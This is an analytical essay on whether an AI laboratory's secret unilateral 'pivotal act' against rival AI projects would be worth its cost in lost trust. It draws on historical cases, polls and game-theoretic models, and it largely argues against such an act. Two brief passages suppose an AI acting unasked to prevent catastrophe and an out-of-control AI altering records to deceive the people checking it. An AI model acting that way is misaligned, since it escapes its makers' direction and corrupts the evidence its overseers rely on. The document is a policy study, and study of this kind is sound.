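Several governments have broken the rules, achieved their immediate aim and then waited for opinion to change. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq had bought from France. Israel believed the reactor served a secret weapons programme and called the attack self-defence. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. Israel's leaders "weathered the international storm", according to a thesis abstract published by History News Network as *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*.

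Some people came to admire the Osirak raid. A writer at Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, quotes a passage crediting it with ending Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions forever. If that were right, the raid would be a good example of success earning approval, but the political scientist Dan Reiter disputed the claim. He argued that the reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium for a bomb, and that Iraq would probably have lost its fuel supply if it had made plutonium illegally. He added that the attack may have made Saddam more determined to get nuclear weapons.

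Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and technically harder route to a bomb, but also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Political support for a weapons option had been "inconsistent at best" before the raid, according to an account of her research in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. Ten years after the raid, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a nuclear weapon. It gave up the programme only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed.

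Much of the praise was therefore for an achievement that was partly imaginary. People may approve of a success without checking it closely, which is encouraging for an actor worried about its reputation but less so for anyone who hopes that approval will depend on real benefits. Thirty years later, historians were still arguing about what the raid had prevented, even though they had Iraqi sources and the danger was a familiar one. They would have much less evidence for judging whether an AI that nobody built would have killed everyone.

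A defender could object that Osirak is not comparable to a pivotal act, which by definition would stop rivals from rebuilding. That is fair, but rivals would still want to rebuild, and the actor would have to keep preventing them. People who might have forgiven a single emergency measure would have to accept an enforcement regime for as long as the danger lasted.

### NATO in Kosovo

Kosovo is a more favourable case for the defender. From March to June 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop its forces from attacking Kosovo's Albanian majority. The following year, an independent international commission called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". It considered the campaign illegal because the Security Council had not approved it, but legitimate because diplomatic options were exhausted and the campaign had freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression.

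NATO also did something close to what Soares recommends. As the bombing ended, the Security Council put Kosovo under UN administration, so the countries that had used force did not claim the right to decide its future alone. Russia and China had opposed the bombing, but both let the resolution pass. A wider process with authority that NATO lacked took over within days.

Much of this depended on conditions that a pivotal act would probably lack. Foreign audiences had seen Kosovo's refugees on television, so they did not have to take the emergency on trust. The alliance that acted had nineteen member governments, and most of the people it said it was helping welcomed it. The UN already knew how to run a mission, whereas no institution is ready to take charge of the world's AI. Even so, the handover did not settle the dispute. Kosovo declared independence in 2008, and Serbia has never recognised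 it.

Western governments had insisted that Kosovo was a unique case, but Vladimir Putin cited it as a precedent in 2014 to defend Russia's annexation of Crimea. A pivotal act that people came to admire might have a similar effect. Its legitimacy would help a good outcome last, but would also give a respected example to the next group that decided it alone could save humanity. Each such group would make the first actor's settlement harder to maintain.

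### The vaccine ruse in Pakistan

In 2011, the CIA used a vaccination campaign in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad as cover to search for Osama bin Laden. It hoped to collect DNA from children in the compound where it suspected he was hiding. It is still unclear whether the campaign obtained any, but American forces killed bin Laden there that May. In July, *The Guardian* revealed the ruse. The Pakistani Taliban, who had been attacking vaccination for years, could now cite a real case of spies posing as health workers.

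Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, measured how vaccination changed afterwards. They used survey records for 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012, and counted a vaccination only if the interviewer could see it on the child's card. They compared children born after the news broke with children old enough that their parents had already decided whether to vaccinate them. They then tested whether the gap was larger in districts where Islamist parties had done well in the 2008 election, because parents there were more likely to hear and believe the Taliban's message. This difference-in-differences method removes fixed differences between districts and any change that affected the whole country equally.

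Vaccination rates in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support fell by 23% to 39% relative to districts at the 10th percentile. Each additional standard deviation of support was associated with a fall of 5.4 to 5.8 percentage points in the share of children who had received a first dose of the polio, measles or DPT vaccine. Polio also increased by about 0.8 cases per district for each standard deviation, nearly doubling the average. Before the news, the two kinds of district had shown no sign of diverging. Changes in the number of vaccination drives did not differ between them either, so the most likely explanation is that parents were refusing the vaccines.

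The estimates would miss a loss of trust that was equally large everywhere, because the method removes any nationwide change. They also can't fully separate the effect of the news from the effect of the propaganda that exploited it. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found larger effects in districts where many people did not follow or trust mainstream media. Girls' vaccination rates also fell by about three percentage points more than boys', as one would expect if parents believed the rumour that the vaccines were meant to sterilise Muslim girls. Exposure seems to have done the most damage where an organised opponent already had an audience.

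This is nevertheless the best evidence here that even a successful operation can make people distrust others who did nothing wrong. Many Americans saw the killing of bin Laden as a triumph, but the parents who stopped vaccinating had no reason to weigh that against their suspicions. The ruse used hepatitis B vaccine in one city, and even the health workers who gave the injections did not know its purpose. Yet parents elsewhere became less willing to accept other vaccines from other workers, and less likely to take a sick child to a formally trained doctor. Safety researchers who had opposed a pivotal act could expect to lose trust in a similar way.

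The damage was smaller among children born after mid-2012, and Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suggest that this may be because vaccination teams had begun to enlist religious leaders to vouch for the vaccines. The deans of twelve American public health schools protested to President Obama, and the White House later announced that the CIA had pledged not to use vaccination programmes as cover again. If the same pattern held for AI, trust would return sooner if people who had no part in the act vouched for safety research and the actor credibly promised never to repeat the act.

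### Trust after a lie

A laboratory planning a pivotal act would have to conceal it, perhaps while signing safety agreements with the rivals it meant to shut down. People would then have to forgive the deception as well as the act. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and Lies*, tested how much difference deception makes. Each of their 262 participants played seven rounds of a game with a partner. The participant could keep $6 or pass it on, in which case it became $18 and the partner decided how much to return. The partner was fictitious, and the experimenters had it return nothing to every participant in the first two rounds and a fair $9 in each later round.

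Only the messages differed. Some participants received false promises before the first two rounds, beginning with a promise to return $12. Before the third round, each participant received a promise to behave well from then on, an apology, both or neither.

Trust recovered well once the partner started to behave fairly, but only if the partner had not lied. Schweitzer and colleagues fitted a curve to the rounds and estimated that deception lowered the long-run probability of passing the money by 0.37, from roughly 0.9 to 0.5, when the partner sent no later message. The apology had no significant effect. The promise made people much more willing to pass the money in the third round, but this effect was far weaker among those who had already heard a false promise. It made no long-run difference to either group.

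Deceptive partners would have earned about $12 a round in the opening rounds, compared with $8.50 for partners who were merely selfish. In the long run, though, the deceptive partners' estimated earnings were only $5.50 a round, compared with $8 for the selfish ones. A secretive laboratory would be making a similar trade-off, except that it would hope to win everything at the start.

The experiment lasted under two hours and involved small sums and students with nothing else at stake, so its figures cannot be applied to governments. The partner had also taken the participants' money, while a successful laboratory would say that it had saved people's lives. Willingness to trust again also varies, and *How Implicit Beliefs Influence Trust Recovery* reports that people who believe moral character can change are more likely to do so after an apology and good behaviour than those who believe it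 is fixed. Still, the experiment's result is a problem for Soares's plan, which depends on people believing an actor that has just deceived them when it promises to hand over power. The actor would have to persuade them mainly through good behaviour, and would need to stay in control long enough to show it.

An actor that had never ruled out a pivotal act would have less deception to answer for. But its rivals would have known what to expect, and its honesty would have caused the fear and suspicion that Critch describes.

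### From states to a company

Israel and the members of NATO had armies, allies and diplomats, and other countries had to keep dealing with them whatever they thought of their conduct. A company lacks this protection, and its host government can arrest its staff, freeze its accounts and give its computers to somebody else. The person in these cases whose position was most like a company's was Shakil Afridi, the Pakistani doctor who ran the vaccination drive for the CIA. Pakistan sentenced him to 33 years in prison even though the American operation had succeeded.

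A company would also find it hard to prove that it had acted alone. If an American laboratory disabled China's AI projects, Chinese leaders would have good reason to suspect Washington, and American leaders would be just as suspicious if a Chinese company did the same to them. The company could then become a target for its government's enemies without having its government's protection. Open state backing would improve its chances of surviving, but other countries would then see a rival power taking control of the world's most important technology, and would be even less likely to regard the act as a service to humanity.

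A pivotal act would also affect far more people than these cases did. Israel destroyed one reactor, mainly claiming to protect its own citizens. NATO bombed one country for the sake of people in one province. A pivotal act would impose losses in every country with AI projects, and no obvious group of beneficiaries would defend it. The favourable outcomes, such as Israel's recovery from condemnation and the verdict on Kosovo, are therefore poor guides to how people would judge a company. The damage in Pakistan is a better guide, because it depended on how ordinary people judged a whole profession after learning that some of its members had served a hidden purpose. AI safety researchers are a smaller profession than nurses, and the public knows much less about them.

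### How much legitimacy would be worth

In the earlier inequality, legitimacy raises *v*, the chance of a lasting good outcome after a success, which the worked example put at 0.6. If acceptance after the event raised *v* to 0.9, which is more than the historical cases support, the gain from success, *s*(*v* − *q₀*), would rise from 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 to 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The expected losses from reduced trust and catastrophe would still total 0.16.

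| Chance of a lasting good outcome after success (*v*) | Gain from success | Balance against restraint | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.03 | −0.13 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | 0.045 | −0.115 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | −0.10 | 0.23 |

The last column, calculated like the earlier break-even figure, shows where the reply could matter. An actor with a 30% chance of success should not try if *v* is 0.6, but should if *v* is 0.9. An actor with a 10% chance should not try in either case.

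Outcome bias, the tendency to judge by results, could cancel even the smaller benefit. In the example, an exposed failure is five times as likely as a success, so a fall in *q₁*, the world's prospects after an exposed failure, does five times as much harm as an equal rise in *v* does good. If outcome bias raised *v* from 0.6 to 0.9 but also lowered *q₁* from 0.10 to 0.04, the expected loss from reduced trust would grow by 0.03, cancelling the actor's gain from legitimacy.

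## Whether trust is already too low to lose

A defender of pivotal acts doesn't have to show that trust would recover if there was already hardly any to lose. One version of this reply is that the public, governments and rival companies already think so badly of safety-minded actors that an exposed attempt could not lower their opinion much further. The other is that rival laboratories already have so many reasons to race that more distrust would not change what they do. A commenter on Critch's April 2022 post took the second view, writing that incentives to race "seem over-determined already".

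Both forms imply that, in the earlier inequality, *q₁* (the world's prospects after an exposed failure) is close to *q₀* (its prospects under restraint). The two forms need different evidence, because people can dislike a company and still rely on its word for some purposes.

### What the polls asked

Polls strongly support the claim that trust is low. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey published on 30 September, 45% of American adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much", 21% had some and 3% had a lot. Lange's *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026) reports on a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 American adults from earlier that month, which had a margin of error of three percentage points. In that poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent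 serious harm to society.

The industry is unpopular in Britain too. Three in five Britons say they are not fans of the AI giants, according to *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026).

These results concern AI companies in general. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a question for Americans dated 13 November, also groups the heads of "major AI companies" together. Respondents must give one answer for both companies that say preventing catastrophe is their main concern and companies that play the danger down. The questions leave out researchers and campaigners outside AI companies, although the trust objection is partly about them.

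Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) comes closer by naming Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-minded lab. In one part of the sample, 14% trusted Anthropic and 30% trusted the US government. Verasight also asked all 1,690 adults in its June survey about the regulations the AI industry has proposed. Of these adults, 43% thought the proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies, 9% thought mainly to protect the public, and a third were unsure.

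Many of these people may have had no settled opinion of Anthropic. According to Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), only 51% had heard of Claude, Anthropic's AI, compared with 90% for ChatGPT. Young people don't seem to give Anthropic much credit for its stated concern with safety. In a poll covered by TechSpot, 24% trusted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, while 26% trusted Google's Sundar Pichai and 21% trusted Peter Thiel, the chairman of the software company Palantir.

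Low trust can still fall, however. In the Quinnipiac figures, 45% have no trust at all, but 53% have at least a little and could lose it. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. In Britain, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* shows that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular than AI firms, so the public can think much worse of an industry than it now does of AI.

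Some of the distrust may reflect agreement with people who warn about AI. In the same Quinnipiac survey, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Euronews (2026) cited a Pew study in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. People who distrust AI companies because the companies seem reckless may well believe campaigners who say the same. If a safety-minded group were caught attempting a pivotal act, it would lose the sympathy of these people, even though they were already recorded as distrustful in the polls.

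### Distrust among people who know the laboratories

Polls of the general public can't show what specialists think, and some specialists think badly of Anthropic. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns about catastrophic risks, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November in its newsletter.

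A defender can fairly say that Anthropic has already lost much of its credibility with people who know its work. But the complaint that it dropped commitments makes sense only if those commitments were worth something. Anthropic lost that trust by changing its policy openly, and it would presumably lose more if it were caught secretly doing something drastic.

The statement also weakens critics' fear that outsiders would blame every safety-minded actor for one actor's pivotal act, because it shows one safety-minded organisation publicly condemning another. Informed people can evidently tell such organisations apart, so a group that had criticised the actor beforehand might keep its standing with officials and researchers. Keeping its standing with the general public would be harder, since half of them may not have heard of Anthropic's main product. After the CIA's vaccine ruse, Pakistani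 parents also lost trust in health workers who had no part in it.

### The trust threshold

A loss of trust does practical harm only if it changes what somebody does. The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how trust affects cooperation between states in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). For Kydd, to trust another state is to believe that it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A state cooperates if it thinks the probability of this is high enough, and the lowest probability that suffices is the trust threshold.

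Suppose two laboratories each decide whether to pause, which counts as cooperating, or to race, which counts as defecting. The payoffs to one of them are:

| Its choice | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | *R* = 4 | *S* = 0 |
| Race | *T* = 3 | *P* = 2 |

The laboratory would rather pause with its rival than race ahead of it, since *R* is greater than *T*. But if the rival is going to race, the laboratory would rather race too than be left behind, since *P* is greater than *S*.

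Let *t* be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is then worth *tR* + (1 − *t*)*S* on average, and racing is worth *tT* + (1 − *t*)*P*. Pausing is at least as good if *t*(*R* − *T*) ≥ (1 − *t*)(*P* − *S*), which rearranges to

***t* ≥ (*P* − *S*) / ((*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*))**

Here *P* − *S* is what the laboratory loses by pausing alone, and *R* − *T* is what it loses by racing when it could have had a joint pause. With the numbers in the table, the threshold is 2/(1 + 2), or two thirds. The laboratory therefore stops cooperating if trust falls from 0.7 to 0.6, but a fall from 0.4 to 0.3 doesn't change its choice, because it was already racing.

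So the reply is sound in principle, and a large loss of trust may do no harm. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 would also change nothing. Exposure does the most damage to relationships just above the threshold, whether or not polls show high trust.

The example covers only one decision, though, and a laboratory that would not pause today might do so later. Kydd argues that the Cold War ended partly because Soviet leaders took steps that would have been too damaging for a state that meant to exploit its rival. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev promised to cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million without demanding anything in return. Trust had been too low for that kind of cooperation for decades, but it still mattered how far it had to rise. If such steps raised trust by 0.1 a year, a laboratory starting at 0.4 would be ready to pause after three years and one starting at 0.3 after four. An extra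 year could matter a great deal in a race to build advanced AI. The laboratory at 0.4 would also be the first to benefit from anything that lowered the threshold, such as better verification.

People also differ in how much trust they have and in how much they need before they will support a politician who takes AI warnings seriously. Even if most people are already below their threshold, an exposed attempt would push some of the others below theirs, which might change the result of a close vote.

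### Racing for other reasons

Critch claimed that planning a pivotal act makes rivals race harder. A commenter replied that the incentives to race are over-determined, meaning that several causes are each enough to produce the race, so adding or removing one makes no difference. Laboratories can already expect money and prestige from getting ahead, and governments worry about falling behind other countries. The commenter added that most advocates of pivotal acts would see much less need for one if somebody could stop the existing race.

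In the table of payoffs, this means that *T* is at least as large as *R*. A laboratory that would rather race alone than pause together with its rival will race however much it trusts that rival, so it has no trust threshold.

That does not hold in the small two-laboratory model described earlier, which assumes a 60% chance of catastrophe. In that model, trust starts to matter once a credible pivotal act becomes possible, and a laboratory should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least one-third likely to do the same. An exposed attempt that convinced rivals such acts were possible would therefore do harm both by making trust necessary and by reducing it.

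The result changes if laboratories think the danger is smaller. With the model's payoffs, racing alone is worth 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the chance of catastrophe, and a joint halt is worth 0, so racing alone is better whenever *p* is below one half. Amodei's estimate of 10–25% is well below that. A laboratory that shared it would race whatever its rival did, and the commenter would be right. But this depends on the model's assumption that catastrophe is only as bad as friendly AI is good. If catastrophe were five times as bad, racing alone would be worth 1 − 6*p*, and a laboratory would prefer a joint halt once *p* exceeded about 17%, which is within Amodei's range.

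The laboratories' public statements suggest that trust does matter to them. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want companies to agree on limits, and Lange reported that 69% of Americans had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. These calls are weak evidence of what a company prefers, because one that would race regardless could say the same to look responsible. But they are still hard to reconcile with a confident claim that nothing could persuade the companies to stop.

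Even if laboratories would race anyway, an exposed attempt might change how they race. A laboratory that fears sabotage has reasons to hide its progress, cut short its safety tests and stop warning competitors about dangerous behaviour in its models. Commercial competition already gives it some reason to do these things, but competing companies still share a good deal of information.

The commenter also argued that rivals would not learn much from discovering a plan. Almost any large, long-term task would fail if the world ended, so a well-aligned AGI might prevent that whether or not its makers had asked it to. Competing laboratories would have to plan for that possibility anyway. This is a reasonable answer to Critch's worry about mere intentions. It is less persuasive about an actual attempt, because a laboratory that has just been attacked has a much more definite reason to fear the attacker.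 The argument also leaves out governments, evaluators and employees, who are not in the race.

### Cooperation already under way

There is quite a lot of cooperation with the laboratories, some of it recent. There would be little if nobody trusted them enough to cooperate.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on 5 December 2026, disclosed that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government before telling the public, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US briefing, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

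This required several kinds of trust. Each company had to rely on the other not to publish first to get the credit. The US government had to rely on both to keep the methods secret and report what they had found. The public still has to take much of the account on trust, although the British confirmation helps. If either company had recently tried to disable its competitors, officials would have had to ask what else it had found with its unreleased models and whether it was keeping some of those findings for its own use.

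A company risks much less by keeping a shared secret than by pausing, because if its rival breaks the agreement, the company loses some credit but not its place in the market. Suppose this raises *S*, the payoff from cooperating alone, from 0 to 1.5 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. The threshold drops from two thirds to 0.5/(1 + 0.5), or one third. A fall in trust from 0.4 to 0.3, which made no difference to a pause, would now end cooperation on the secret. So even where trust is too low for an ambitious agreement, an exposed attempt could destroy existing modest ones.

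Outside evaluators are another example. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors working inside the company under agreed terms. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

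The companies are trusting the assessors with commercial secrets, and the assessors are staking their reputations on having seen enough to judge. Both sides therefore appear to have enough trust for this arrangement. A company secretly preparing a pivotal act would have to deceive the assessors or keep the work from them. If the attempt became public, people would ask why the assessors had missed it, and governments would have less reason to accept their assurances about other companies. If the assessors discovered the plan, other companies with something to hide might decide not to let them in.

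Employees also cooperate, mostly by staying in their jobs. Public resignations such as Jacob Coxon's show that some have stopped trusting their employers, but the laboratories still depend on thousands who have not.

Rival laboratories seem to trust each other too little for a full pause, since none has paused, but enough to share some dangerous findings. Trust between the laboratories and the US government is high enough for the government to receive warnings. American laboratories and the Chinese government have much less cooperation to lose. The claim that trust has run out is therefore most plausible for the agreements that would do most to prevent catastrophe, and least plausible for the working relationships that might lead to them.

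### The OpenAI board in 2023

Nobody has exposed a real pivotal-act attempt, but safety-minded people have been involved in other scandals. One began on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Many observers assumed the directors were worried about safety, partly because some had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and funds much work on AI risk. According to OpenAI's summary, a law firm's review later concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

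After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted him out, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, lost their seats. The board had legal authority over the company but depended on employees and investors who did not trust its judgement. It had given them little explanation.

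The damage outside OpenAI is harder to find. The European Union reached agreement on its AI Act less than three weeks later. Toner testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024, so lawmakers were still willing to listen to a director whom OpenAI's staff had helped to drive out. This supports the reply, because a failure that many people blamed on safety concerns did not rule out cooperation. But the directors had used powers they legally held, announced their decision the same day and threatened no other company, so a laboratory that had attacked its rivals could not expect the same reception from senators.

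### Effective altruism after FTX

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022 after misusing its customers' money. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the best-known supporters of effective altruism and had given large sums to causes including AI safety. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* (2023) reports a survey of members of the movement that the research organisation Rethink Priorities ran in December 2022.

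About half of the respondents said the crisis had made them concerned about the movement's central organisations, their leaders, or the community and its norms. More than 30% had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leadership. Yet most respondents still trusted its organisations, and average satisfaction with the community fell only slightly and remained positive. The survey was voluntary and aimed at members, so it probably missed anyone who had left in disgust.

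The general public had much less trust in effective altruism to lose, mainly because so few people knew about it. In an earlier survey, from the spring of 2022, Rethink Priorities estimated that only about 7% of American adults had heard of effective altruism, even by a lenient test. Most people know just as little about AI safety researchers, but this helps a defender of pivotal acts less than it might seem to. FTX was famous as a cryptocurrency company, and many people could follow the story without learning about effective altruism. An attempt to stop the world's AI projects would be a story about AI safety from the start, and for many people it would be the first thing they learned about the field.

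### Make Sunsets in Mexico

The Make Sunsets case is more like a pivotal act because it involves unilateral action meant to protect the world. In April 2022, Luke Iseman, who later co-founded Make Sunsets, released two balloons carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide in the Mexican state of Baja California. He hoped to promote solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate, and Iseman had not asked the authorities for permission. *MIT Technology Review* reported the launches that December.

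About three weeks later, Mexico's environment ministry announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments in the country. It complained that the company had acted without notice or the consent of the government or nearby communities. The announcement applied to everyone, including researchers who had spent years arguing for careful experiments with public consent, some of whom had strongly criticised the launches. Make Sunsets moved to the United States and continued operating.

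The response was severe for a harmless act by a tiny company. It is hard to say how much cooperation was lost as a result, because no major outdoor experiment was under way in Mexico, and the ministry also cited the risks of geoengineering and the lack of international rules for it. Still, researchers could have asked for permission before the launches, and afterwards they faced an announced ban. Few Mexicans can have had a high opinion of solar geoengineering researchers beforehand, since few would have heard of them, but officials had been willing to leave the subject alone until this one unauthorised act.

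A similar reaction to AI could have mixed effects. The Mexican ban restricted a technology whose supporters see it as protective, whereas a frightened government might restrict the AI development that safety-minded actors want to slow. But the government might also refuse to let outside organisations help with enforcement, or put its own AI programme under military control.

### What is left of the trust cost

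In the worked example, an exposed failure lowers the world's prospects from 0.3 to 0.1. Some of that fall is doubtful, because a full pause among rivals may already be out of reach, many members of the public have no trust left, and politicians kept listening to safety-minded people after the OpenAI affair. The reply offers much less evidence that governments, evaluators and employees would carry on as before. The evidence doesn't support a precise number, but halving the fall seems more reasonable than removing it. The table shows both, with the break-even chance of success calculated the same way as earlier.

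| World's prospects after an exposed failure (*q₁*) | Trust cost | Balance against restraint | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.13 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.03 | 0.18 |

If the reply is completely right, an exposed attempt loses no trust, and an actor needs only about half the chance of success it needed before. An actor with a 25% chance should then try, but not if the reply is wrong. The actor in the example still should not try, because it has only a 10% chance, and its expected gain of 0.03 is smaller than the expected loss of 0.06 from causing a catastrophe itself.

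## Whether trust matters once a crisis has begun

Some defenders of pivotal acts accept that an exposed attempt would damage trust, but argue that the damage would stop mattering once an AI was plainly out of control. They expect that frightened governments and companies would then act on self-interest, using force where they could, taking help from anyone who offered it, and shutting down dangerous systems because the alternative was worse. In their view, nobody would ignore a warning that might save their life just because the laboratory giving it had behaved badly years earlier.

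If so, the world's prospects after an exposed failure (*q₁*) would stay close to its prospects under restraint (*q₀*), however much people resented the attempt. The reply doesn't cover cooperation that might have prevented the crisis.

### Inspection in place of trust

The reply's best support comes from arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other in 1972, when they agreed to limit their long-range missile launchers, but each could count the other's silos from space. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched crews destroy them, visited sites at short notice, and kept watch outside one missile plant in each country for 13 years. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

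The earlier threshold example, in which pausing alone is worth *S* = 0 and racing alongside the rival is worth 2, helps explain why inspection works. Suppose inspectors would catch a cheating rival a quarter of the way through the agreement, and the paused laboratory would then start racing. That laboratory would get 0 for a quarter of the time and 2 for the rest, so *S* rises to 1.5. As in the example of companies keeping a shared secret, this lowers the trust threshold from two thirds to one third. An exposed attempt that lowered trust from 0.7 to 0.4 would therefore end an unverified pause but not an inspected one.

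More generally, if inspectors need a fraction *d* of the agreement's length to catch a cheat, the loss from being cheated is 2*d* and the threshold is 2*d*/(1 + 2*d*).

| Share of the agreement that passes before detection (*d*) | Payoff from pausing alone (*S*) | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.09 |

Inspection can also restrain a rival that does not deserve trust. Suppose the rival values racing alone at 5 and a joint pause at 4, so it would cheat if it could do so without being caught. If inspectors catch it after a quarter of the time, it gets 5 until then and 2 afterwards, an average of 2.75. That is less than the 4 it would get from the pause, so self-interest alone would give it reason to keep the agreement.

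In an emergency, however, inspectors may be too slow. If they need two weeks to detect cheating, the threshold for a two-year agreement is below 0.04. For a laboratory deciding whether to shut down for two days, that is too late, and the threshold returns to two thirds. The 1987 treaty took six years to negotiate, and its inspectors looked for large metal objects from known factories. Trust was also growing by then, partly because Gorbachev accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

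### Warnings that nobody can check in time

Suppose a laboratory announces that a dangerous AI is spreading through the world's data centres, and asks its competitors to switch off their systems for two days. The competitors could check some things within hours. They could search their networks for intruders, and if power meters were already in place, they could see whether other data centres had shut down.

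Those receiving the warning could not quickly tell whether the laboratory believed it, since a false alarm would also slow down everyone who obeyed it. They also could not tell whether the laboratory's AI was under control, because the laboratory itself might not know and the AI might have altered the records. The request might be a trick to leave competitors defenceless.

Let *h* be the probability that the warning is genuine, *L* the loss from ignoring a genuine warning, and *C* the loss from obeying a false one. Obeying is the better choice if *hL* > (1 − *h*)*C*, which rearranges to

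***h* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)**

If *L* is 9 and *C*, the harm from a needless two-day shutdown, is only 1, competitors should obey whenever *h* is above 0.1. The defender is right in this case, because a fall in *h* from 0.6 to 0.3 would not change the competitors' decision. But if a false request could be the first step in a takeover, *C* might also be 9. The threshold would then be 0.5, and the same fall in credibility would lead competitors to ignore the warning.

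An exposed pivotal act would lower *h* and raise *C*. If a laboratory had tried to disable its competitors and later asked them to shut down, they would have reason to suspect that the request was another attack. Financial fraud might also make people doubt a laboratory's word, but it would give competitors little reason to suspect an attack.

### Compliance in two epidemics

Epidemics provide some evidence on whether people in danger follow advice from authorities they distrust. *Public Health and Public Trust* (Blair, Morse and Tsai, 2017) reports a survey conducted in Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, in December 2014 and early January 2015. This was during the Ebola epidemic, which killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. The researchers randomly selected 78 neighbourhoods, 20 households in each and one adult per household. They interviewed people in person, and 95% of those approached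 took part.

Each person's trust score was based on six questions about the government's competence and honesty. Five more questions covered behaviour, such as keeping chlorinated water at home, avoiding physical contact and obeying the curfew. People with low trust were much less likely to take precautions or obey restrictions. They were also less likely to support contentious measures such as having government health workers bury the dead.

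Distrustful people knew as much about Ebola's symptoms and transmission as everyone else. This counts against the reply's assumption that people who understand a danger will protect themselves whoever tells them to. Blair and colleagues also found that people who trusted international aid organisations were no more likely to comply than those who did not. If AI were similar, a respected independent group could not easily stand in for a government that people had stopped believing.

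The survey can't show that distrust caused the disobedience. People who trusted the government may have exaggerated their compliance, and people who had suffered hardship during the epidemic trusted it less. Interviewers also avoided neighbourhoods with known active cases, so the results might not apply to people in the most immediate danger, whom a defender would expect to care least about trust.

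A crisis can also rebuild trust, though in the 2014-16 Ebola epidemic this came too late for many of the people who died. Arthur, Horng and colleagues (2022) report in *Community trust of government and non-governmental organizations during the 2014-16 Ebola epidemic* that early control measures failed amid fear and mistrust, but that trust seemed to improve towards the end of the epidemic as cases fell.

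The evidence from COVID-19 covers far more people but is less direct. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. After adjusting estimated infection rates for conditions such as altitude, population density, income and season, they found that trust in government and trust in other people were associated with fewer infections, but standard measures of pandemic preparedness were not.

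If these associations were causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have cut global infections by 12.9% (uncertainty interval 5.7% to 17.8%). For trust in other people, the estimate was 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%). But countries with high trust differ from others in many ways, and Bollyky and colleagues could not explain most of the variation in infections.

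Both epidemics required millions of people to change their daily habits, often where nobody could watch them. An AI emergency might depend on a few dozen companies and governments, and a state can order a data centre on its territory to close and send police to enforce the order. Public trust would therefore probably matter less in the first hours of an AI emergency than it did in the epidemics. Compliance between countries, though, would again be largely voluntary.

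### The promise about missiles in Turkey

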